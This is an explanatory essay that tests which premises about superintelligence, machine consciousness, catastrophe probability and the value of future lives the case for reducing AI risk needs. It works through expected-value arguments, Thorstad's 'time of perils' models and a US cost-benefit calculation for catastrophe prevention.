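# Which Premises About Intelligence, Consciousness, Probability and Future Value the Case for Reducing AI Risk Needs

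## What it means for an argument to need a premise

Work on reducing AI risk includes technical research into how AI systems behave, tests for dangerous abilities, and proposals for regulation. Many people who do or fund this work also hold strong views on other matters. They may think that machines will soon far surpass humans, or that machines could have experiences. Some put the chance of human extinction this century at one in ten or higher. Some believe that people who will live thousands of years from now matter more in total than everyone alive today. Critics who reject one of these views often reject the work too, and supporters sometimes present the views and the work as a package.

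A person can reject one of an argument's premises and still keep its conclusion if the argument works without that premise, or if a premise that is easier to believe can replace it. The contested views used to support reducing AI risk therefore need not be accepted or rejected together. We can test how much the case depends on them by removing each in turn and seeing how much of it remains.

### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and "AI safety"

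A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or harms people on a very large scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Where to set the threshold for "very large" is a matter of choice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI developers' safety policies, quotes one company's definition of a catastrophic outcome as one with "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects". The definition does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage, so two people could accept it while thinking of disasters of very different sizes.

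Existential risk is a narrower idea. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined it as the risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early or permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would be a catastrophe on any definition, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be existential even if it killed few people. Extinction is therefore only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. The others are permanent stagnation, a technologically mature civilisation with an incurable flaw, and a good start that later events ruin.

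Bostrom deliberately left open whether everything this definition covers would be terrible, noting that some extinctions might be relatively benign according to some theories of value. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why philosophers disagree about how bad early extinction would be. Some doubt that anything is lost if people are never born. Others give preventing suffering much more weight than creating happiness, and a few think that other animals would be better off without us. Calling a risk existential therefore doesn't establish how much anyone should care about it without a further premise about value.

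Researchers who work on "AI safety" may have different risks in mind. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish two usages of the term. On the "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, so work on biased algorithms or leaks of private data belongs as fully as work on extinction. On the "Catastrophic Conception", the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They found both usages in a single Wikipedia article, which opens with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then singles out existential risk. They recommend the broader Safety Conception.

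Later papers still differ on what AI safety covers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who approached advanced AI as an existential risk. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety in terms of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, up to existential threats. *Astra* (2026), a taxonomy of 37 classes of AI safety risk in India's digital public services, excludes existential and catastrophic risks as speculative in India's current circumstances. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses "safety" as engineers of safety-critical systems do, and warns against treating a system as safe merely because it does what its builders intended.

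Published research looks more like the broad usage. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the kind of risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers. Papers directly about existential risk were in the smallest of the eight groups. The review probably understates the amount of work on existential risk, since it left out the online forums where much of the discussion takes place and its search ended in November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not dismiss existential risk, but they worry that tying the whole field to it will shut out researchers who come to safety from other directions and make people who doubt the predictions resist safety measures.

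The dispute over what to call AI safety matters because the broad definition makes the case for it too easy. If preventing any harm from any AI system counts, then one faulty medical program is enough to justify some spending, and the argument needs none of the contested views. The case for work that lowers catastrophic risk is harder to make and more interesting.

### Expected value, and whose lives it counts

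Most arguments about such work compare actions by their expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. Scott Alexander (2022) gave an example in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*. Suppose you can either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth, and that poverty is a tenth as bad as death. The first option is worth as much as averting 1 billion × 0.1 = 100 million deaths. The second is worth the same, because it averts 10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million deaths in expectation.

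This is a tie for someone who counts only the people now alive, but preventing the war is far better for someone who also counts everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. Alexander admitted that he chose the figures to get this result, and he doubts that real choices often come out so evenly. Still, the example shows where a premise about future lives enters a calculation.

Philosophers call the two ways of counting person-affecting and impersonal. On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only through their effects on particular people, here usually those already alive. Thornley explains in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that such views typically imply that nobody is ever required to create extra people, all else being equal. On an impersonal view, additional good lives count in favour of an outcome. Holtug (2004), in *Person-affecting moralities*,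 states the impersonal idea as the claim that welfare is good without qualification, whether it goes to someone who already exists or to someone new.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in what we ought to do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. Commenting on Alexander's essay, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that longtermists consider protecting future generations "a" key moral priority, while strong longtermists consider it "the" key one. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) defends the strong version by appeal to the vast number of beings who may one day live. Holding an impersonal view is not enough to make someone a longtermist, because a person can value extra lives and still doubt that anything done today will reliably affect those lives.

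### Six premises, two of them easy to miss

The contested views fall into four groups. The first is about what machines can do, especially whether there will be superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The second is about whether such a system would be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system, and whether it would therefore be a moral patient, a being whose interests count for its own sake. The third is about the probability of disaster, which people in the field informally call p(doom). The fourth is about how much future lives count morally.

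Two more premises often go unstated. One concerns tractability, or how much a given amount of work or money would lower the risk. A 10% chance of disaster is no reason to pay for research that leaves the chance at 10%. The other is that the money would not do more good elsewhere. Greaves and MacAskill make this comparison explicitly, using the distribution of antimalarial bednets as an approximate upper bound on how much near-term good a given sum can do.

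### The test

A premise is needed for a conclusion if the argument fails without it and no weaker premise repairs it.

Suppose an insurance agent tells a homeowner that her house will probably burn down, that a fire would ruin her, and that she should therefore buy a policy. She knows that houses on her street almost never burn, so the argument fails as stated. A much weaker premise repairs it, namely that there is a small chance of fire, large enough to justify the price of the policy. The case for buying the policy therefore needs some chance of fire, since nobody should insure against the impossible, but it doesn't need a fire to be likely. It also needs the unstated premise that the company will pay up, which corresponds to tractability in the AI case.

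A premise is sufficient if it establishes the conclusion when combined with undisputed background facts. If the homeowner knew that her house would burn down next March, that would be sufficient to show that she should buy insurance, but it isn't needed. A premise merely strengthens the case if it adds to reasons that were already enough. Old wiring in the walls, for example, makes the policy worth more to her, but she would have reason to buy it anyway. A premise's role depends on the conclusion. Old wiring only strengthens the case for insurance, but it may well be needed to show that she should tear out the walls before she mends the roof.

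Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, applied something close to this test to existential risk. Alexander and others had suggested that the danger to people now alive was reason enough to work on it. Lifland estimated the cost of saving a life when future people are given no weight. For AI, he used a guess from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another $100 million a year would cut the risk by 1% of its size, and assumed 30 years of such spending, or $3 billion. With a 10% total risk and 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 million lives in expectation, at $375 each. His comparison figures were $450 for animal welfare work to achieve the equivalent of saving one human life, and $4,500 per life for global health charities such as those that distribute bednets, an estimate from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

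On these numbers, AI work comes out twelve times better than bednets even without counting future people, which seems to support Alexander. But Lifland thought estimates this rough could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, so he treated the options as about equally good. He concluded that strongly prioritising existential risk may require caring about future people, and that otherwise it depends on far from obvious claims about tractability and the moral weight of animals.

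Whether an argument needs a premise can depend on what else it assumes. For example, a confident enough claim about the tractability of AI risk could replace concern for future people. That claim is a different premise, though, not a weaker one, and many people will find it harder to believe. The test also applies to only one argument at a time, so even if one argument needs a premise, another may reach the same conclusion without it.

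Commenters on the post raised two more problems with the numbers. One pointed out that over a century the people now alive will gradually die and others will replace them, so a calculation that counts only present people should not credit the work with saving all 8 billion. Lifland's figure for existential risk work in general, $125 to $1,250 per life, came from a proposal about what funders should be willing to pay, and another commenter suspected that the proposal already took future lives into account. If so, the figure depends on the premise that Lifland had removed. Both corrections would strengthen Lifland's case.

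### Four conclusions of rising strength

"We should reduce AI risk" can mean at least four things:

- Some work that lowers catastrophic risk from AI is worth funding.
- Governments should spend large sums on it.
- This work should come before other good causes.
- The world should delay AI development for a long time.

Each calls for more than the one above it, and support for one does not automatically carry over to the next. One reason is diminishing returns. In the discussion of Lifland's post, one commenter supposed that $10 billion might lower existential risk by a percentage point today, while the next point might cost $100 billion or more. An argument for spending the first $10 billion may therefore not justify spending another $100 billion.

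Large public spending and priority over other causes also face different standards. A government can judge whether a programme is worth its cost to its own citizens by how much it is willing to spend per expected death averted. A donor who wants to do the most good has to compare the programme with the best opportunity anywhere in the world, as Lifland pointed out, so a programme can easily pass the government's test and fail the donor's. A stronger moral premise also does not always make a better case for public spending. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, object that governments acting on the longtermist argument would impose extreme burdens on the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They rely on standard cost-benefit analysis instead.

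The case for a long delay is different again, because people could die while waiting if advanced AI would have cured their diseases. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Concern for people now alive can therefore be a reason both to support safety research and to oppose a long wait for its results. Conversely, someone who thinks the danger is grave and the research hopeless has a reason to favour delay but no reason to fund the research.

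### Arguments that avoid taking sides

The simplest way to use a contested premise is to assert and defend it. Some arguments for reducing AI risk are designed to avoid having to do so.

A conditional argument supports an action if a stated condition holds, but does not claim that the condition will hold. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model if tests show that the model can help build a biological weapon. A sceptic who expects the tests to find no such ability can still support the promise.

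A portfolio argument is a case for dividing resources among several moral or empirical outlooks instead of acting on one. A foundation that cannot decide how much future lives count might give part of its budget to AI risk and part to bednets.

A robust-decision argument favours a policy because it does acceptably across many possible futures, not because it is best in the most likely one. It suits deep uncertainty, where the parties do not know or cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities.

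## The argument from the size of the future

The best-known philosophical case for reducing existential risk depends on contested premises. It starts from the number of people who could one day live, which is so large that even slightly improving their chance of existing seems worth more than almost anything else we could do.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could sustain 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling it. If future people were computer simulations of human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk still matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions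 of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

In 2013 Bostrom made the same point with a much smaller future. If nobody ever leaves Earth, and it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, the future holds 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) saves 100 million lives in expectation. He proposed that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, a rule of thumb he called maxipok.

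In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill compare spending on bednets with spending on AI risk. They estimate that $100 spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would cut that risk by 1%, an absolute reduction of 1 in 100,000. If the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the lowest of their three estimates, each $100 does as much good as saving 100 lives. On their main estimate of 10²⁴, it does as much good as saving a trillion.

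Greaves and MacAskill's case depends on AI more than their discussion of asteroids and pandemics suggests. On the lowest estimate of the future's size, $100 saves only 0.02 lives if spent on pandemic preparedness and 0.00003 if spent on further asteroid detection, so neither saves more than bednets. AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives as bednets for the same money. But Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work, so the example that does best with a small future also has the weakest data.

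### The premises

We can set out the argument these works share as follows:

1. (Ethical) An additional good life makes the world better, even though nobody would have missed out if that person had never existed.
2. (Ethical) A life counts equally whenever someone lives it.
3. (Ethical) The better option is the one with the higher expected value, even if that value comes from a tiny probability of an enormous gain.
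4. (Empirical) If humanity gets through the near future, a vast number of good lives will follow, in expectation.
5. (Empirical) Work done now can lower the probability of an existential catastrophe.
6. (Empirical) Spending the same money on people in the near future would do much less good.

It follows that reducing existential risk does far more good than the best near-term alternative. The premises include neither a high p(doom) nor conscious machines. Greaves and MacAskill include digital minds in their larger estimates of the future population, but not in their lowest.

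The argument relies heavily on not discounting future welfare merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, an endless future with a steady population is worth only about 100 years of the present. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument. Bostrom thought in 2003 that the argument could accommodate some discounting, but this can be true only if the rate is extremely low or shrinks over time. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% favoured a zero rate.

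The argument also has to get from what would be best to what we ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill do this with the principle that we ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and the option violates no serious moral constraint. *In defense of stakes sensitivity* defends this principle as extremely modest. Some philosophers deny that tiny benefits to each of a huge number of people can add up to a duty. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could also expect to make only a tiny difference to any particular person, and may still have had a duty to fight. They concede that a donor who chooses not to fund global health may be giving up a chance to save many identified lives, which the soldier was not.

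### If every century is as dangerous as this one

The premise that the future will be vast depends on how dangerous later centuries will be. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad grants the ethical premises for the sake of argument and disputes this one. He argues against combining the view that existential risk is very high with the view that reducing it is astronomically valuable, as people often do.

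He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so this century contributes (1 − r)v in expectation, the next contributes (1 − r)²v, and so on. The series sums to v(1 − r)/r. If r is 20%, the expected value of the entire future is 4v, or the value of four centuries.

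Now suppose that we can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later risk. Surviving this century secures the value of the century itself plus the expected value of everything after it:

v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r

The cut raises our chance of surviving by fr. The gain is the extra chance multiplied by what survival is worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. If f is 0.1, we gain a tenth of a century, however dangerous the world is. With r at 20%, the cut raises our chance of survival from 80% to 82%, and survival gives us five centuries on average, so we gain 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. With r at 0.2%, survival gives us 500 centuries on average, but the cut raises our chance of it by only 0.0002, so we again gain 0.1. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut is more likely to save us, but the future we can expect is shorter. Even eliminating this century's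 risk would gain only one century.

Measuring the cut in percentage points might seem fairer, since halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one, but it further weakens the pessimist's case. A one-point cut is worth 0.01v/r, so its value falls as the risk in every century rises.

Thorstad also considers other assumptions that could make reducing risk more valuable. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk gains half a century. If the value grows with the square of that number, the cut gains 4.5 centuries, and with the cube, 60.5. If the value grows exponentially and the risk stays at 20% per century, the value of the future becomes infinite once each century is worth at least 25% more than the one before. Thorstad thinks that such growth cannot go on indefinitely. Extending a growth rate of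 2.1% a year would give each person an income of more than $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries, and he doubts that welfare keeps pace with wealth anyway. Assuming instead that our work lowers the risk in every century helps little. A 10% cut in all of them, starting from 20%, gains five-ninths of a century.

The simple model still puts AI work among the good things to fund, though it no longer supports the claim that this work is astronomically better. If we use Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI, with 10 billion lives per century and a permanent risk of 20%, survival is worth 50 billion lives. Spending $1 billion to lower the risk by 1 in 100,000 then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, compared with about $4,000 each for bednets. This twofold advantage means little, because the estimate of what the money achieves could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

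### A time of perils

Thorstad thinks the pessimist's best response is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan held that a civilisation enters a "time of perils" once its technology can destroy it, and becomes much safer if it learns to manage that technology.

Suppose the risk is 0.2 this century and 0.0001 in every later one. If we survive this century, we can expect 1/0.0001 = 10,000 centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still raises our chance of survival by 0.02. The gain is 0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century in the simple model. The gain is larger only because we now expect later centuries to be safer, since the work's effectiveness and this century's risk are unchanged.

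The table gives the gain, in centuries, from the same 10% cut for different lengths of the perilous period and different levels of risk after it. The figures for a single century use the formula that Thorstad applies to the longer periods.

| Risk per century after the perils | 1 perilous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
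| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The very large estimates of the value of reducing risk hold only if the perilous period is short and risk is very low afterwards. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same chance every day for a year. The first should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has.

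Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate depends on a similar assumption. They reach 10¹⁴ lives by supposing that civilisation lasts 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each. We should expect it to last that long if the risk averages about 1 in 10,000 per century.

The risk might fall this far if humanity grows wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Ord lists virtues, such as patience and unity, that a whole civilisation might acquire. Thorstad finds this short on detail and doubts that the virtues could reduce the risk enough. Unity, for example, could help because a country with 5% of the world's people might neglect dangers that fall mostly on others. But if all countries acted as one, they would consider the safety of only twenty times as many people, and the 200-century result requires the risk to fall by a factor of 2,000.

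A second argument comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people in the model grow richer, they care less about additional consumption and have more to lose if they die, so society shifts workers and research towards safety. Under some conditions, existential risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he objects that consumption drives the risk in the model, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. The result also requires society to divide its resources optimally, and the same pessimists complain that society badly underfunds safety.

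Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6, so by his estimates nearly all the danger comes from human activity. Thorstad doubts that an AI able to take over Earth would leave a colony on Mars alone. The distances between stars might offer protection, but only after many millennia.

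Thorstad sets aside, for lack of space, the argument most relevant to AI risk, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage every other danger. Bostrom similarly suggested in 2013 that a technologically mature civilisation would have superintelligent advice and few dangerous inventions left to discover. This argument relies on superintelligence both as a danger and as the reason to expect safety afterwards. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology can still fear accidents and misuse, but needs another reason to think that later centuries will be safe. The other risks must also fall, because if engineered diseases and everything else still add up to 1% a century, the gain from eliminating AI risk drops from 200 centuries to two.

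None of these arguments shows that the risk will probably fall to 1 in 10,000, but the argument for astronomical value needs only a fair chance that it soon will, provided that we are willing to act on expected value. Suppose you give a 10% chance to the risk falling to that level after this century, and a 90% chance to it staying at 20% forever. The expected gain from a 10% cut is then 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 20 centuries.

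### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Even if all the premises are true, they establish less than many longtermists believe. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) distinguish two views called longtermism. Minimal longtermism holds that philanthropists, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to a few existential risks from technology, for the sake of the far future. Expansive longtermism adds that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every choice anyone makes, and that all this would remain true even if the world already spent more than half its income on such work.

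They think that the standard argument supports only the minimal view, because it concerns the value of a little more spending at today's levels, and a field usually funds its best projects first. To show how much these diminishing returns matter, they suppose that the world spends 0.001% of its income, about $1 billion a year, on reducing existential risk. They assume that each doubling of spending brings the same benefit, so the value of an extra dollar halves when spending doubles, and they assume the same about people's consumption.

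Suppose an extra dollar for risk reduction does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. Giving everyone in the world $500 would take about 4% of world income. At that level of consumption, an extra dollar for risk reduction would do as much good as a dollar of consumption once risk spending had grown tenfold, to 0.01% of world income. The best split between consumption and risk reduction is therefore 4 to 0.01, or 400 to 1, which gives risk reduction slightly less than 0.25% of world income. If the dollar for risk reduction instead does 10,000 times as much good, the same reasoning gives risk reduction about 71%. Greaves and Tarsney think the evidence leaves room for both ends of this range, and they report that longtermists hold views at both.

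The higher figure alarms people who picture a population living on rice and beans to free workers for safety research. Greaves and Tarsney think it somewhat more plausible that focused safety work would soon run out of good projects. After that, the best ways to lower the risk might be things people want anyway, such as good government and education. They also doubt that people would tolerate such austerity for long.

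### Extra lives, distant effects and tiny probabilities

People who hold person-affecting views reject the premise that additional lives make the world better. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that, on their view, if nobody now alive will live to see humanity spread into space, extinction would shorten existing lives by an average of about 40 years. He judged this a disaster in the same range as world poverty and disease, which makes preventing it very important but not the overriding goal.

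Greaves and MacAskill reply that an AI catastrophe need not leave the future empty. A superintelligent system, or a dictator who controls one, might rule a large population for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing this would make future lives better without changing how many there are. Many person-affecting views can count that as an improvement, although the narrowest cannot, because different people would exist depending on whether the takeover happens. The reply also holds if the future will contain more misery than happiness, since making it better is good even if it remains bad overall. Unlike an argument based only on extinction, this one assumes that AI will be powerful enough to fix the course of civilisation and, if the population consists mostly of machines, that their lives matter morally.

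A different worry is that we are clueless about the distant effects of our actions. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. Bringing the scientific revolution forward might have done enormous good, but these people would not have thought of it and might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. We may be just as unable to tell which actions would help the far future.

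The best reply is that extinction is permanent. We can't trace the effects of an ordinary good deed through a thousand years, but to see the value of preventing extinction, we only need to predict whether our work lowers a risk in the coming decades. Greaves and MacAskill think it is too pessimistic to say that AI safety research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This seems right for research in general, though not for every project. Ord, for example, wants much more work on existential risk but opposes research into deflecting asteroids, because the same technology could steer one towards Earth. The reply also works only if survival lasts once we have secured it, which again requires the premise that later risk will be low.

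Cluelessness also affects the numbers. Greaves and MacAskill give an example of beliefs on which AI spending would do less good than bednets: that the future holds only 10¹⁴ lives, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that $1 billion would reduce that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms. They consider this combination unreasonable but accept that others may disagree. On those figures, bednets do 25 times as much good as AI spending, so a sceptic could hold much less extreme beliefs and still favour bednets. With a permanent 20% risk, the original estimate makes AI work only twice as good as bednets, so halving the estimate of what the money achieves makes the two equal.

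The last objection concerns tiny probabilities. Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but if you take it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved. *Against longtermism*, an essay from 2020, warns that by adjusting the numbers one could use this kind of reasoning to defeat the case for any charity. An example in Bostrom's 2013 paper gives this worry some support. He assumes a 1% chance of 10⁵² future lives and values cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10²⁰ lives. A reader who could not make sense of this figure asked about it in a forum post, *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. Multiplying the inputs gives 10³⁰, which is ten billion times the stated result.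 A calculation whose conclusion survives an error that large gives little guidance about how much to spend.

Greaves and MacAskill give two answers. The first is that refusing such gambles creates other problems. Suppose a series of bets starts with a certain benefit, and each later bet offers a much larger prize at a very slightly lower chance of winning. Someone who prefers the first bet to the last must either refuse, at some step, to accept a very slightly lower chance in exchange for an arbitrarily larger prize, or have circular preferences. The second, more practical answer is that the probabilities are not so small. They estimate that $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts on long drives to guard against a risk of about one in a million. This is a good reply for a government or a large foundation. But a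 donor of $10,000 might have one chance in ten billion of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that the objection may have force in that case.

### Which conclusions the argument can support

If we grant its premises, the argument easily shows that some work to lower catastrophic risk from AI is worth funding. This holds even if the risk doesn't fall in later centuries, as long as the estimates of what the money achieves are roughly right.

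The size of the future matters most to the claim that reducing AI risk should come before other good causes. That claim needs nearly every premise on the list, plus a fair chance that the danger soon passes. Even then, it holds only for donors who are free to choose among causes, and only until the best projects are funded. Other work may also deserve equal priority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against maxipok, claiming that even for strong longtermists, many other projects rival existential risk reduction in expected value.

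Even the cautious end of Greaves and Tarsney's illustration implies a very large increase in public spending, to 0.25% of world income. That is about $250 billion a year, 250 times what they assume the world spends. This shows that such spending would do a great deal of good, but not that a government may ask this much of citizens who do not share the argument's ethical premises.

The argument supports a long delay to AI development only if we add the premise that the delay would reduce the risk from AI by more than other dangers add while we wait. Bostrom would accept a delay of 10 million years to reduce risk by one percentage point, but that trade assumes that waiting lowers the total risk. Suppose that waiting a century would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 5%, that other dangers carry a 6% risk of extinction in the meantime, and that safe AI would end those dangers whenever it arrived.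 Our chance of survival would then be 90% if we go ahead now and about 89% (0.94 × 0.95) if we wait. If the other dangers carried a 1% risk instead, waiting would be better, with a survival chance of about 94%.

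## Cost-benefit calculations that count only people now alive

A government that acted on the argument from the size of the future would be relying on a view about unborn people that many of its citizens reject. Governments already decide how much to spend on safety without settling how much future generations count. They compare the cost of a measure, such as a crash barrier or an air-quality rule, with the number of citizens it will save. Several authors have applied this method to catastrophic risk. If they are right, the case for large public spending on AI risk needs no premise about the far future, though it still needs one about what the money achieves.

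### What a government will pay to avert a death

The method depends on the value of a statistical life, which is the sum a government is willing to spend per expected death averted. Suppose a safety measure lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 10,000 drivers by 1 in 10,000, so that on average one fewer driver dies each year. If each driver would pay $1,180 for this, the value of a statistical life is the total they would pay, $11.8 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small risks. It isn't the price of a particular person's life, and hardly anyone would accept certain death in exchange for it.

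Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a lower risk of death, or by observing what they spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million to allow for uncertainty. Agencies also discount future costs and benefits at 2% to 7% a year. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required agencies to do cost-benefit analyses for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules when agencies gave too little attention to the results.

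The modest ethical premise here is that a government should buy safety for its citizens at roughly the price they would pay themselves. Someone can accept it with any view, or none, about people who do not yet exist.

### A package for the United States

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider three possible causes: AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. They use Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 10% existential risk from AI, a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is 1.85% per decade.

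They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if such a catastrophe happens, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. After allowing for people who die of something else first, they estimate the average American's risk over the decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

They then propose a package of measures for the US government. Its costs over ten years are as follows.

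| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness, as in the Biden administration's 2023 budget | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors rivers and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |

The total is $319.6 billion, and they allow for $400 billion. They assume, without deriving the figure, that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They ask the reader to imagine a vast number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

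The benefit follows in five steps:

1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by 5/9 as much, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only at the end of the decade, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.
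5. About 80% of the years of life saved go to Americans who are already alive, and their share is worth about $517 billion.

The package therefore passes the test even when the calculation counts only Americans now alive, uses the lowest value of life in the official range and the highest discount rate, and assumes the whole cost is paid at the start. Shulman and Thornley find it more reasonable to assume a 0.5-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate. The benefit is then about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

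This margin shrinks if the calculation values each year of healthy life, as health economists often do, instead of each whole life. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version gives a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. At $50,000, an older threshold that American researchers still use, the package as a whole would fail the cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley believe that many of its parts would pass.

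The five steps don't use the 17% risk of catastrophe, which only makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points believable. A reader who thinks Ord's estimates are several times too high can still accept the calculation, but not one who puts the total risk for the decade below 0.1%, which is too small to cut by that much.

We also learn little about AI in particular from the calculation, because nearly all the money goes to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley show that this spending would pay for itself even if the worst threat were another pandemic like Covid. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. A government could therefore agree to almost all the spending without accepting any claim about AI.

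On the same cautious figures, spending $10 billion on AI safety research alone is worth it for Americans now alive if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. That is a small fraction of the 1% risk per decade that Ord's estimate for AI implies. Whether the research would achieve that reduction is an empirical question, and Shulman and Thornley offer no evidence on it beyond their judgment about the package as a whole.

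### What a democratic government can ask of its citizens

Shulman and Thornley chose this method because they think the longtermist argument goes too far by justifying extreme sacrifices for even a tiny reduction in existential risk. A government that acted on it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk. It might build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never come out. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut Social Security, many kinds of medical care, and funding for parks and sport. Shulman and Thornley think the government would lose the support of most of its citizens, and that it would be wrong to force these policies on them anyway.

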